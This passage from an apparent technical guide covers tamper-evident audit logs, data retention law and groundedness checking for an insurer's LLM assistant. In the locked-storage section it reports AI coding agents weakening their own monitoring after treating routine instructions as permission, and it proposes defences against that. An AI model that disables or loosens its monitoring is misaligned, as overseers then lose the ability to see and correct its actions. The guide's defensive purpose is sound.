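Changing even one character of a record gives it a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash of the record before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log of this kind, with the word "GENESIS" in place of the missing hash before the first record. Here are three of the insurer's records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

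| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, told a member "Needs approval first" | GENESIS | 3f7a |
| 2 | 10:03, told a member "Yes, it's covered" | 3f7a | b21c |
| 3 | 10:04, blocked a call from the marketing tool | b21c | 90de |

Suppose someone changes record 2 to "No, it isn't covered." The hash of the new text is e58d, which doesn't match the stored b21c. If the forger replaces the stored hash too, record 3 still lists b21c as the previous hash. A checking program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

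A more careful forger would also recompute record 3 and everything after it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds to write each record to a chain. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a day of 100,000 records in about five seconds. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the forger's reach has a copy of a later hash. If the insurer's auditor had written down 90de that evening, they could detect the forgery because the rebuilt chain would produce a different hash.

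The newest record can also be altered or deleted without detection, because no later record contains its hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-record log, checking the chain detected the change at every position except the last.

### Proving one record without showing the others

To check one record against a trusted hash taken at the end of the day, an auditor needs every record in between. For a complaint about a morning call, that could mean giving the auditor details of tens of thousands of other members' calls.

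A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash, the root, remains. In this small tree, A to D are the hashes of four records, and H means "the hash of":

```
             root = H(AB, CD)
            /                \
     AB = H(A, B)       CD = H(C, D)
       /     \            /     \
      A       B          C       D
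```

To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the insurer gives the auditor that record plus two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root the insurer published earlier, the record is unchanged. The auditor learns nothing about the other three records except those two hashes.

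Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof:

hashes needed = log₂(number of records), rounded up

A proof for one record among the insurer's daily 100,000 takes 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total, because 16 levels can hold only 65,536 records and 17 can hold 131,072. A proof for one record among a year's 36.5 million would take 26 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, the public record of websites' security certificates, uses the same structure for billions of entries.

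Bindschaedler and colleagues build a tree for every 100 records and chain each root to the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Their trees also revealed changes to the last record in the log, because the program had already computed a root that covered it.

### Storing the root out of reach

Someone who controls the whole log can still write a second version with its own valid chain and trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this too, and only anchoring detected it. Anchoring means regularly sending the latest root to a place where the log's owner can't change it. There are several such places:

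| Where the root goes | Whom a checker has to trust | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Locked storage in a separate company account | The company | Internal audits |
| A timestamping authority, which signs each hash with the time it arrived | The authority | Both sides have agreed on the authority |
| A transparency log, which anyone can read and nobody should be able to rewrite | The log's operator | Both sides already use that log |
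| A public blockchain | The network that runs the chain | The parties never agreed on anyone neutral |

The cost of using a blockchain depends heavily on the network. Using assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the insurer's volume, that is about $840 a year on the secondary network or $2.5 million a year on Ethereum.

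An independent timestamp should satisfy the members, auditors and regulators who will be involved in most of the insurer's disputes, so the insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain. If it sends a root for timestamping every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's records unnoticed, and an hour averages about 4,170 records.

### What the hashes cannot show

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal that the wrapper failed to write a record. If a call bypasses the gateway, or the logging code crashes before recording it, every hash in the log will still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. The insurer still has to compare its record count with the provider's usage figures.

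Hashes also can't show whether a record was true when it was written. If a bug makes the wrapper record that it showed the member the plan passages when it actually showed the model's answer, the chain will preserve the mistake. An intruder who controls the gateway can also add false records that pass every check, though records anchored earlier remain protected.

### Locked storage and separate credentials

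A hash can show that someone changed a record, but it can't recover the original. Write-once storage preserves the original because it blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, administrators with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the account's owner.

Compliance mode is safer against a dishonest administrator, but it makes mistakes harder to fix. If the insurer accidentally locked a batch of unencrypted questions for ten years, it could not delete them until the ten years were over.

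The gateway should have permission to add records but not to read, change or delete them. The storage should belong to a separate cloud account with its own administrators, and neither the assistant nor any AI agent should hold credentials for it. Malware like the October version of LiteLLM could then write false entries, but it couldn't erase the earlier ones.

An agent can damage a log without touching the stored records by turning off the logging. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring systems in October after taking routine coding instructions as permission. If the insurer lets a coding agent maintain its gateway, a person should approve any change to the logging settings. An alert for a sudden drop in records should run somewhere the agent can't reach.

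### Who may read the text

The documentation for llmshieldr warns that its audit logs can contain sensitive prompts, retrieved documents and answers. The same is true of the insurer's text store, and few employees need to open it:

| Role | What they can read |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Metadata, without members' codes |
| Auditor | Policy facts, decisions and reason codes |
| Complaints officer | Text of the calls in an open complaint |
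| Nurse reviewer | A random sample of answers and questions, without members' codes |
| Storage administrator | Encrypted files, but no keys |

The person who manages the encryption keys should not also manage the storage, because one employee could then read everything. Each time someone decrypts a call, the system should record who did it and why. If a complaints officer opens 300 conversations on a day with two complaints, they should have to explain why.

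Bindschaedler and colleagues limit access further by giving each record its own key. Their program derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then derives each record's key from the batch key. An auditor investigating three records gets three keys and can't work out the others. This protection fails if a court forces the owner to hand over the batch key, because anyone who has it can derive every key in the batch.

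### Deleting text without breaking the chain

If the insurer put members' questions directly into the hashed records, deleting one question would break the chain just as tampering does. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chatbot transcripts, identifies this as a limitation of traditional secure logs, which cannot represent a legitimate deletion.

The insurer's separate encrypted text store avoids this, because the chain covers only the metadata and a hash of the text. The insurer can delete text by destroying the key that decrypts it. The hash stays in place, so the chain still passes its check, but nobody can read the text. This works even for copies in backups or locked storage, provided the insurer also destroys every backup of the key. The insurer should then add a record with the deletion date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

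Derived keys complicate deletion. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, destroying one record's key doesn't make the record unreadable, because the program can derive the key again from the batch key. The insurer would have to destroy the batch key and re-encrypt everything else in the batch. It would be simpler to use a separate random key for each member and month. The insurer could then delete one member's text by destroying all of that member's keys. It could delete an old month by destroying everyone's keys for that month.

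The keyed hash of a short question also remains after the question is erased, so anyone with the hashing key could still check a guess such as "Does my plan cover an abortion?" To prevent this, the wrapper can add a random value to the text before hashing it and store that value only inside the encrypted copy. Destroying the encryption key then makes guesses impossible to check.

The metadata remains, including the member's code and the documents her question drew on. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends partly on whether such metadata can still be linked to a person. A stricter deletion would also remove the table entry that links the code to her name.

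The insurer doesn't have to grant every deletion request. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal duty or handle a legal claim. HIPAA lets members see their records and ask for corrections, but gives them no general right to erasure. A member in Ohio who asks the insurer to delete a disputed answer may therefore get a refusal, and the insurer should tell her why.

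### Which laws apply to the insurer

The duty to keep a log depends on what the AI system does and where it is used. The table compares the help assistant with a second invented system that sets prices for individual health cover:

| Rule | Period | Help assistant | Pricing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | At least six months | Probably not covered | Covered if it prices policies for people in the EU |
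| GDPR | No longer than necessary | Covered if the insurer offers it to people in the EU | The same |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Six years for required documents, unclear for logs | Covered | Covered if it uses members' electronic health information |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three years for business communications | Not covered | Not covered |
| US bank model-risk guidance | None | Not covered | Not covered |

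### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its logging duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so an insurer has to choose its own for a pricing system.

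The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing system is both. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Paragraph 6 of Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets a matching duty for deployers. Financial institutions that fall under EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with their other regulatory documents.

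These duties were to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An insurer that launched a pricing system in 2026 and rebuilt it in 2028 would probably lose the exemption.

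Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's list of draft examples, classifies a system that predicts a group's annual medical costs and turns them into a premium as high-risk. A system that checks whether a health claim is valid under the policy falls outside this category. The help assistant should too, because it only explains plan documents, which is even further from pricing. These examples are not final law. The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until July 23, 2026.

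Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, explains that the Act applies to a non-EU insurer only if it places a system on the EU market or people in the EU use the system's output. The Act therefore doesn't cover the insurer's US pricing, but it could cover a policy priced for an employee who lives in Germany.

### The GDPR's upper limit

The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while the GDPR limits the maximum. The GDPR's storage-limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), sets no fixed number of months but allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. If the logs of an insurer's pricing system in the EU contain applicants' medical details, the insurer has to keep them for six months and then justify any longer period. A deadline for challenging a premium is a good reason to keep them longer, but the chance that they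 might be needed someday is not.

The GDPR can apply if the insurer deliberately offers the assistant to people who live in Spain, but it generally doesn't apply just because a US member opens the assistant while on holiday there.

### The six-year question under HIPAA

HIPAA matters most for the help assistant. Its Security Rule requires insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, according to the text quoted in Aptible's *HIPAA Audit Log Retention Requirements*. The word "examine" means somebody has to review the log, not just store it. This provision, 45 CFR 164.312(b), doesn't set a retention period.

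A separate provision, 164.316(b), requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years. The period starts when the document was created or when it was last in effect, whichever is later. If the insurer's written policy on health data runs from January 2026 to June 2028, the insurer has to keep it until June 2034. It should keep the matching versions of its Rego rules for the same period, so that an investigator can see how the policy worked in practice.

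It isn't clear whether audit logs count as such documents, and Schellman, a compliance assessor, presents both sides. The six-year rule also covers written records of an "action, activity, or assessment", but the US health department (HHS) has never defined those words, according to *How Long Must Audit Logs Be Retained* (2023), an article from a law firm. In a 2017 newsletter, HHS described audit trails as a record of "system activity", which suggests that the rule covers them, but the newsletter didn't mention any retention period.

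Keeping the metadata for six years is the sensible choice for the insurer. Six years of it would come to about 440 GB, which costs around $10 a month to store, so there is little reason to rely on the narrower reading.

How long to keep the text of questions and answers is harder to decide, because the text is much more sensitive than the metadata. Metadata shows who used the system, when, and under which rules, which seems enough to document "activity". The insurer mainly needs the text for disputes, so it can keep it for as long as a member may appeal or sue over coverage. That period varies by state and type of plan, and state insurance law or a Medicare contract may require the insurer to keep the text longer.

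HHS is unlikely to resolve the question soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the planned date for its final changes to the Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists them as a long-term action.

### Rules for brokers and banks

Securities firms face more detailed rules. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for clients, to keep communications about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Since the rule was amended in 2022, firms can store electronic records either in write-once form or in a system whose audit trail can recreate the original after any change. A health insurer isn't a broker-dealer, but a sister company that sells investments might be, and its assistant's answers to clients would probably count as business communications.

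FINRA, the industry body that oversees US broker-dealers, confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. The report creates no new legal duties, but a firm that ignored it would struggle to justify being unable to reconstruct an answer.

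OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, replaced the bank regulators' 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage these tools under their general risk-management duties. The regulators said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

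The exclusion might not cover a bank's whole wrapper. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, and it leaves out fixed rules. A policy written in Rego would therefore not count as a model, but a conventional classifier that scores answers for toxicity arguably could.

### When a lawsuit overrides the schedule

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search its models' answers for copies of their articles. The order covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as well as API traffic that OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI therefore kept data from businesses with no connection to the lawsuit for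 longer than those businesses expected. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR).

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

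With ZDR, the insurer's calls would have stayed outside the order, but its audit log could still become evidence in a lawsuit involving the insurer. In US federal courts, a party has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if no judge has issued an order. If the member with the MRI bill has her lawyer send a letter, the insurer has to stop deleting her records at once.

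The wrapper therefore needs a legal hold, a setting that stops scheduled deletion for selected records. Staff should be able to apply it by member, date or document ID, since a tampered plan document could lead to claims from hundreds of members. The hold has to stop the job that destroys encryption keys as well as the one that deletes files, because encrypted text is useless as evidence without its key. When the case ends, someone has to lift the hold so that scheduled deletion can resume.

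## Checking an answer against the documents it was drawn from

To catch a wrong answer before a member reads it, the wrapper has to compare the answer with the plan passages included in the request. An answer is grounded if those passages support every claim in it. In this check, a hallucination is any claim the passages don't support, even if it is true.

### Four sentences about a deductible

Suppose a member asks how her deductible works if she needs an MRI. The search step finds five lines of the plan:

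- **A.** The deductible is $1,500 per calendar year.
- **B.** Members pay the full cost of imaging until they meet the deductible. After that, the plan pays 80%.
- **C.** Imaging means MRI, CT and PET scans.
- **D.** Preventive care is exempt from the deductible.
- **E.** Imaging at an out-of-network clinic has a separate deductible of $3,000.

The assistant replies: "Your deductible is $1,500 and resets each January. You pay the full cost of an MRI until you reach it. After that, the plan pays 90%. Preventive care is exempt."

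A checking program splits the answer into single claims, finds the lines in the documents that are relevant to each claim, labels each claim and then combines the labels.

| Claim | Lines | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The deductible is $1,500 | A | Supported |
| The deductible resets each January | A | Supported |
| A member pays the full cost of an MRI until she meets the deductible | B, C | Supported |
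| After she meets it, the plan pays 90% of the cost of an MRI | B, C | Contradicted |
| Preventive care is exempt from the deductible | D | Supported |

One contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole answer. If the assistant had added that members can pay in instalments, that claim would be labelled "not addressed" and would also be enough to flag the answer. A program that averaged the labels instead would rate the answer 80% supported, even though it gives the wrong price.

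The program does not check line E, because the answer contains no claim about out-of-network clinics. If the model had written 80%, the answer would have passed. A member who had already met her $1,500 deductible would expect to pay $400 for a $2,000 scan, but at an out-of-network clinic she could owe all $2,000.

### Splitting the answer and finding the evidence

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the claims should follow from the answer, cover everything in it that someone could verify, and keep their meaning when read alone. These aims can conflict. "After that, the plan pays 90%" needs extra words to make sense alone, and the model may add the wrong ones, such as "after she meets the out-of-network deductible". The checker would then judge a claim that the assistant never made. *TriQua*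 (2026) reports this fault in VeriScore, an older tool whose claims were the easiest to understand alone but sometimes contained information that was not in the original text.

Splitting an answer into smaller claims doesn't always help. A program could break "the plan pays 80% for an MRI after the deductible" into "the plan pays for MRIs" and "the plan has a deductible". Both are true, but the split loses the condition that the deductible must be met before the plan pays.

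Evidence for a claim is harder to find in fifty pages than in five lines. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the source into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and has a language model compare every claim with every window. If the evidence for a claim is spread across several windows, the claim looks unsupported in each, so the model then checks it again against the full text. This second check raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% on one test set. It also raised recall on another, but added enough false alarms to cancel the benefit.

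### Five ways to label a claim

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A passage and a claim | A support score | A small model on the insurer's own server | Evidence split across passages |
| Token-level detector | Passages, question and answer | Highlighted words | About the same | Many subtle errors |
| Language-model judge | The same, plus instructions | Labels, reasons and quoted evidence | One or many model calls per answer | Changes in certainty, such as "may" becoming "will" |
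| Exact check | Numbers, quotations and citations, plus the source | Match or no match | Almost nothing | A real number attached to the wrong thing |
| Logic check | The answer and a set of encoded rules | Whether the answer follows from the rules | Staff time to write and review the rules | Anything mistranslated or never encoded |

### Small entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether a passage supports a claim. Early systems differed mainly in how much text they compared at once. SummaC (2022) scored pairs of sentences, and AlignScore (2023) worked on larger chunks. Training them was difficult because there were few hand-labelled examples of hallucinations, so MiniCheck (2024) used GPT-4 to write faulty examples.

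These models are still attractive because they are small. HHEM-2.1-Open, from the software company Vectara, has 110 million parameters and can run on the insurer's own machines, so no outside scanner receives the member's question.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, compared detectors on four collections of human-labelled summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the better of each language model's results from two sets of instructions.

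| Detector | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck-Roberta-L | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Not published | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Claim splitting helped the two smallest models and hurt the others. Part of the difference for the language models may come from the instructions, which differed between the two columns. Still, the insurer shouldn't assume that splitting catches more errors. Its clearer advantage is showing a reviewer which statement is wrong.

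### Detectors that mark individual words

A token-level detector reads the documents and the answer in one pass and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. In the deductible answer, it would ideally flag only "90%". LettuceDetect, an open-source example, was trained on RAGTruth, a large collection of answers in which people had marked the unsupported phrases.

When Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on freshly labelled answers, 91% of the text it highlighted was unsupported, but it found only 13.5% of the unsupported text. It may have missed so much partly because of its training data, since the original RAGTruth labellers had missed most of the same errors. The detector also doesn't return the source line that proves a phrase wrong, so a nurse reviewing the flag would have to find that line herself.

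*CORTEX* (2026) describes a token-level method that relies on a model's internal representations, so the insurer could use it only with an open model on its own machines.

### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the source, the question and the answer, and is instructed to decide whether the source supports the answer. It can also output an explanation and quote the relevant line, which makes flagged answers much easier to review.

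Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested judges for a Google benchmark against human ratings of 320 answers. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge and instructions | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older wording | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| GPT-5, older wording | 19 | 18 | 79.1% |
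| Gemini 2.5 Flash, newer wording | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, newer wording | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge here too, since the most accurate judge caught the fewest bad answers. For the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues chose the last two judges in the table, which best balanced the two kinds of error.

A slight change in the instructions also made GPT-5 catch more than twice as many bad answers, but nearly quadrupled its false alarms, so the insurer's audit record should include the version of the instructions as well as the model's. These judges are at least a year old. Newer models may do better, but the insurer would have to test that on its own answers.

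Models tend to rate their own output favourably, so the benchmark uses judges from two companies. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses three model families and measures how often they agree. Judges that agree can still be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. The insurer would also need another health-data agreement to use a judge from another company.

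Examples seem to help more than extra judges. Tamber and colleagues gave a judge nine summaries of the same article, with the errors already marked by people, and had it assess a tenth. On FaithBench, a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% balanced accuracy with the examples, while the best result without them was 68.8%. The insurer could do something similar for common questions, because thousands of members ask about the same few pages. Nurses could mark the errors in a handful of MRI answers, which could then be given to the judge along with each new answer.

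The cost depends on the number of calls to the judge. For the deductible answer and a 40-sentence source, the method in RT4CHART could take 19 calls: four to split the sentences into claims, ten to compare five claims with two windows, and five to check the claims against the full text. With the cheap GPT-4o mini as judge, Yu and colleagues paid about $0.0104 per answer. At that price, checking all the insurer's answers would cost $1,040 a day, or around $380,000 a year. They suggest using the method for audits after a change to the prompt, search step or model, which would need only a sample of answers.

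### Numbers, quotations and citations

Ordinary code can do part of this check without a model, by extracting every number from the answer and searching the source for each one. It would flag "90%", which appears nowhere in lines A to E.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes the software company FlowX's approach, which combines exact matching with fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in how a value is written, and also checks arithmetic between fields. The insurer needs arithmetic checks too. If a member has paid $900 towards her $1,500 deductible, "you have $600 left" is correct even though $600 appears in no document, so the program should do the subtraction before flagging the figure as an error.

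Matching alone can't fully check an answer against its source documents. The incorrect statement "Your deductible for an MRI at an in-network clinic is $3,000" would pass because $3,000 is in line E. Yu and colleagues found a similar error in RAGTruth. The source described 100 sick people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers are in the source. Only about a quarter of the errors they added to the labels were numerical or logical. The largest group, at 39%, were generalisations that went further than the text.

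Quotations are simpler to check. If the assistant puts wording from the plan in quotation marks, code can confirm that those exact words appear in the cited passage. The check should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, but it should fail if a word such as "not" is missing.

Courts have sanctioned lawyers over citations that nobody checked. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions over false AI-generated citations, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute.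 According to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), another court suspected AI use in July and referred the attorney for possible discipline.

A simple existence check would catch an invented case. The program extracts the case name, volume and page number, looks them up in a legal database and flags anything it can't find. It has to compare the name as well as the numbers, because a made-up case can carry the citation of a real one. But the check will approve a real case that held the opposite of what the brief says, and one that a higher court has since overturned. To catch the first error, a person or program has to read the opinion. To catch the second, the program needs a database that tracks later rulings.

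For the insurer, a citation might be "Gold plan, imaging section". Code can confirm that the request included that passage, but a judge or an entailment model still has to check that the passage supports the sentence citing it.

### Checking an answer against encoded rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails, compare answers with formal rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying technique, in which a language model translates written policy into SMT-LIB, a notation that a program called a solver can reason about. For the MRI question, the insurer's rules might look like this in simplified form:

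```
in_network and deductible_met → plan_share = 80
out_of_network and not separate_deductible_met → plan_share = 0
```

A language model then translates each answer into the same terms. "After you meet your deductible, the plan pays 90%" becomes `deductible_met → plan_share = 90`. The solver finds that the plan pays 80% for an in-network member who has met her deductible, so the answer conflicts with the rules.

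This method can also catch the missing exception. If the answer gives the right figure, 80%, but doesn't mention networks, the solver can find a case in which the member has met her ordinary deductible, goes to an out-of-network clinic and gets nothing. Amazon has a separate result for statements that the rules allow in some cases but don't guarantee. The wrapper could respond to that result by asking the member which clinic she plans to use.

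The solver's reasoning is exact, but the model can mistranslate the text it gives the solver. If the model turns "has a deductible" into `deductible_met`, the solver will correctly prove something about the wrong statement. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on detecting mistranslations that don't change the solver's verdict. Such an error can go unnoticed in testing and then produce a wrong verdict on a different question.

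Someone also has to review the encoded rules for every plan and update them whenever the plan changes. This work is worthwhile for eligibility, deductibles and payment shares, where a few rules cover many questions. There may be no rule for checking an answer about how to prepare for an MRI.

### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell

All three cloud companies offer a ready-made grounding check. In 2025 they described their services roughly as follows:

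| Service | What the wrapper sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: groundedness detection in Azure AI Content Safety | The answer, the source text and optionally the question | Whether the answer has ungrounded parts and where they are, with an optional explanation |
| Amazon: contextual grounding check in Bedrock Guardrails | The source, the question and the answer | One score for grounding and another for relevance, with a threshold for each |
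| Google: check grounding API | The answer and a list of facts | A support score from 0 to 1, with the facts that support each claim |

Charges depend on the amount of text, so the insurer pays for the plan passages as well as the answer. Amazon's relevance score addresses answers that are faithful to the plan but about the wrong benefit, which grounding alone doesn't.

None of these services can detect an exception that the answer omits or a source that is out of date. They also limit input length and the supported languages, and those limits change, so the insurer should check them before signing. Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial detector but none of these three. The insurer would learn more from a few hundred of its own answers, labelled by nurses and benefits staff, than from any vendor's general accuracy figure.

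### How far people agree on the labels

RAGTruth has been the standard test for checking answers against their source documents. It contains 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers to questions, summary requests and requests to describe structured data. As late as June 2026, *CORTEX* called it the only public retrieval benchmark in which people had marked phrases precisely enough for token-level tests.

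RAGTruth's labels are badly incomplete. Annotators rechecked 408 of its test answers for a successor, RAGTruth++, and increased the number of phrases marked as unsupported from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then built RAGTruth-Enhance from nearly the whole test set. An AI auditor disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of 2,675 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each of those. They found at least one unsupported phrase in 676 answers that had originally been labelled as having none.

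They compared several detectors on both successors:

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth++: recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | RAGTruth-Enhance: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 92% | 23% | 91% | 55% |
| Vectara's commercial detector | 100% | 27% | 89% | 61% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 85% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 81% | 98% | 66% | 99% |

RAGTruth++ is probably the fairer test, because the RT4CHART paper also corrected the labels in RAGTruth-Enhance, and an AI auditor chose which labels to recheck. A random check of 70 labels the auditor had accepted found more than 98% correct, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Both sets also contain a far larger share of faulty answers than the insurer's 2%, so precision on the insurer's traffic would be much lower.

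The simplest alternative, a single prompt to GPT-4o mini with no claim splitting, did fairly well, catching 63% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth++ at 86% precision. It was poor at locating the error within an answer, and claim splitting helped most with that task.

Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. Labellers of FaithBench's 750 summaries could call an unsupported statement "benign" if general knowledge backed it up, or "questionable" if the classification was unclear. By Tamber and colleagues' figures, 151 summaries, about one in five, fell into those two groups. The team left these out when scoring detectors, so the scores cover only the clearer cases.

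The same disagreements will come up at the insurer. For example, the assistant might add that an MRI doesn't use X-rays, which is true and harmless but isn't in the plan. The labelling guide needs a rule on whether such additions count before anyone measures a scanner against the labels.

### What the public leaderboards measure

FACTS Grounding tests whether models can answer from a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer has to be grounded in the document and also address the request. Without the second condition, a model could score well with statements like "your plan has rules about imaging", which are grounded but unhelpful. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

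Vectara has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and reports the share of summaries that its own detector flags. When the company introduced this version of the test in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

Both leaderboards rely on automatic judges, so their scores include the judges' mistakes. If a detector misses many faults, the true rates could be considerably higher. The two boards also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro scored within a percentage point of GPT-5 and well above Claude Opus 4.5 on FACTS, but was outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. All these results predate Claude Opus 5.5, and neither board uses insurance questions, so the insurer can't use them as its own error rate.

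### When a grounded answer is still wrong

The most obvious failure is a bad source. If the insurer changes its imaging benefit on January 1 and the search step still returns the 2026 document, the assistant will give wrong answers that pass every groundedness check. The same applies if someone has tampered with the document. Comparing each document's effective dates with the date of the member's treatment can prevent the first problem. Asking for the date of the scan is better than assuming it is today, because members often ask in December about care they expect in January.

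Catching missing exceptions requires checking in the other direction, from the source to the answer. A judge could list the conditions in the retrieved passages and look for each one in the answer, but it would flag the absence of many that don't apply. The insurer could instead tag a few important exceptions in its plan documents. Ordinary code or a small classifier would then require any answer about what members pay for imaging to mention the out-of-network deductible. This still fails if the search step didn't retrieve line E, unless the wrapper stores the tags separately.

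Answers that drop a hedge from the source document are harder to catch. Yu and colleagues found that their system could treat a cautious statement and a definite one as equivalent when both were about the same topic. For an insurer, "the plan may cover a second MRI" and "the plan covers a second MRI" are different promises. The labelled test set should therefore include pairs of answers that differ only in words like "may", "usually" and "with approval".

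The labels can also be wrong. RT4CHART flagged 92% of faulty answers, but it identified only 41% of the answers containing a contradiction as contradictory. So the insurer shouldn't treat "not addressed" as a minor fault and focus only on "contradicted".

Tables should have their own tests. RT4CHART did best on answers written from structured data, but the structured data in RAGTruth has labelled fields. A plan's cost table may lose its column headings when software converts the PDF to text, leaving "80%" and "60%" side by side without labels. The checker may then approve either number as the in-network share.

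Vectara found that its detector generally flagged a larger share of summaries when the articles were longer, and more for complex texts than for simple ones. The models may have made more mistakes on these texts, or the detector may have, or both. The insurer can limit the problem by sending a few relevant passages instead of the whole plan, as long as it includes the exceptions that apply to them.

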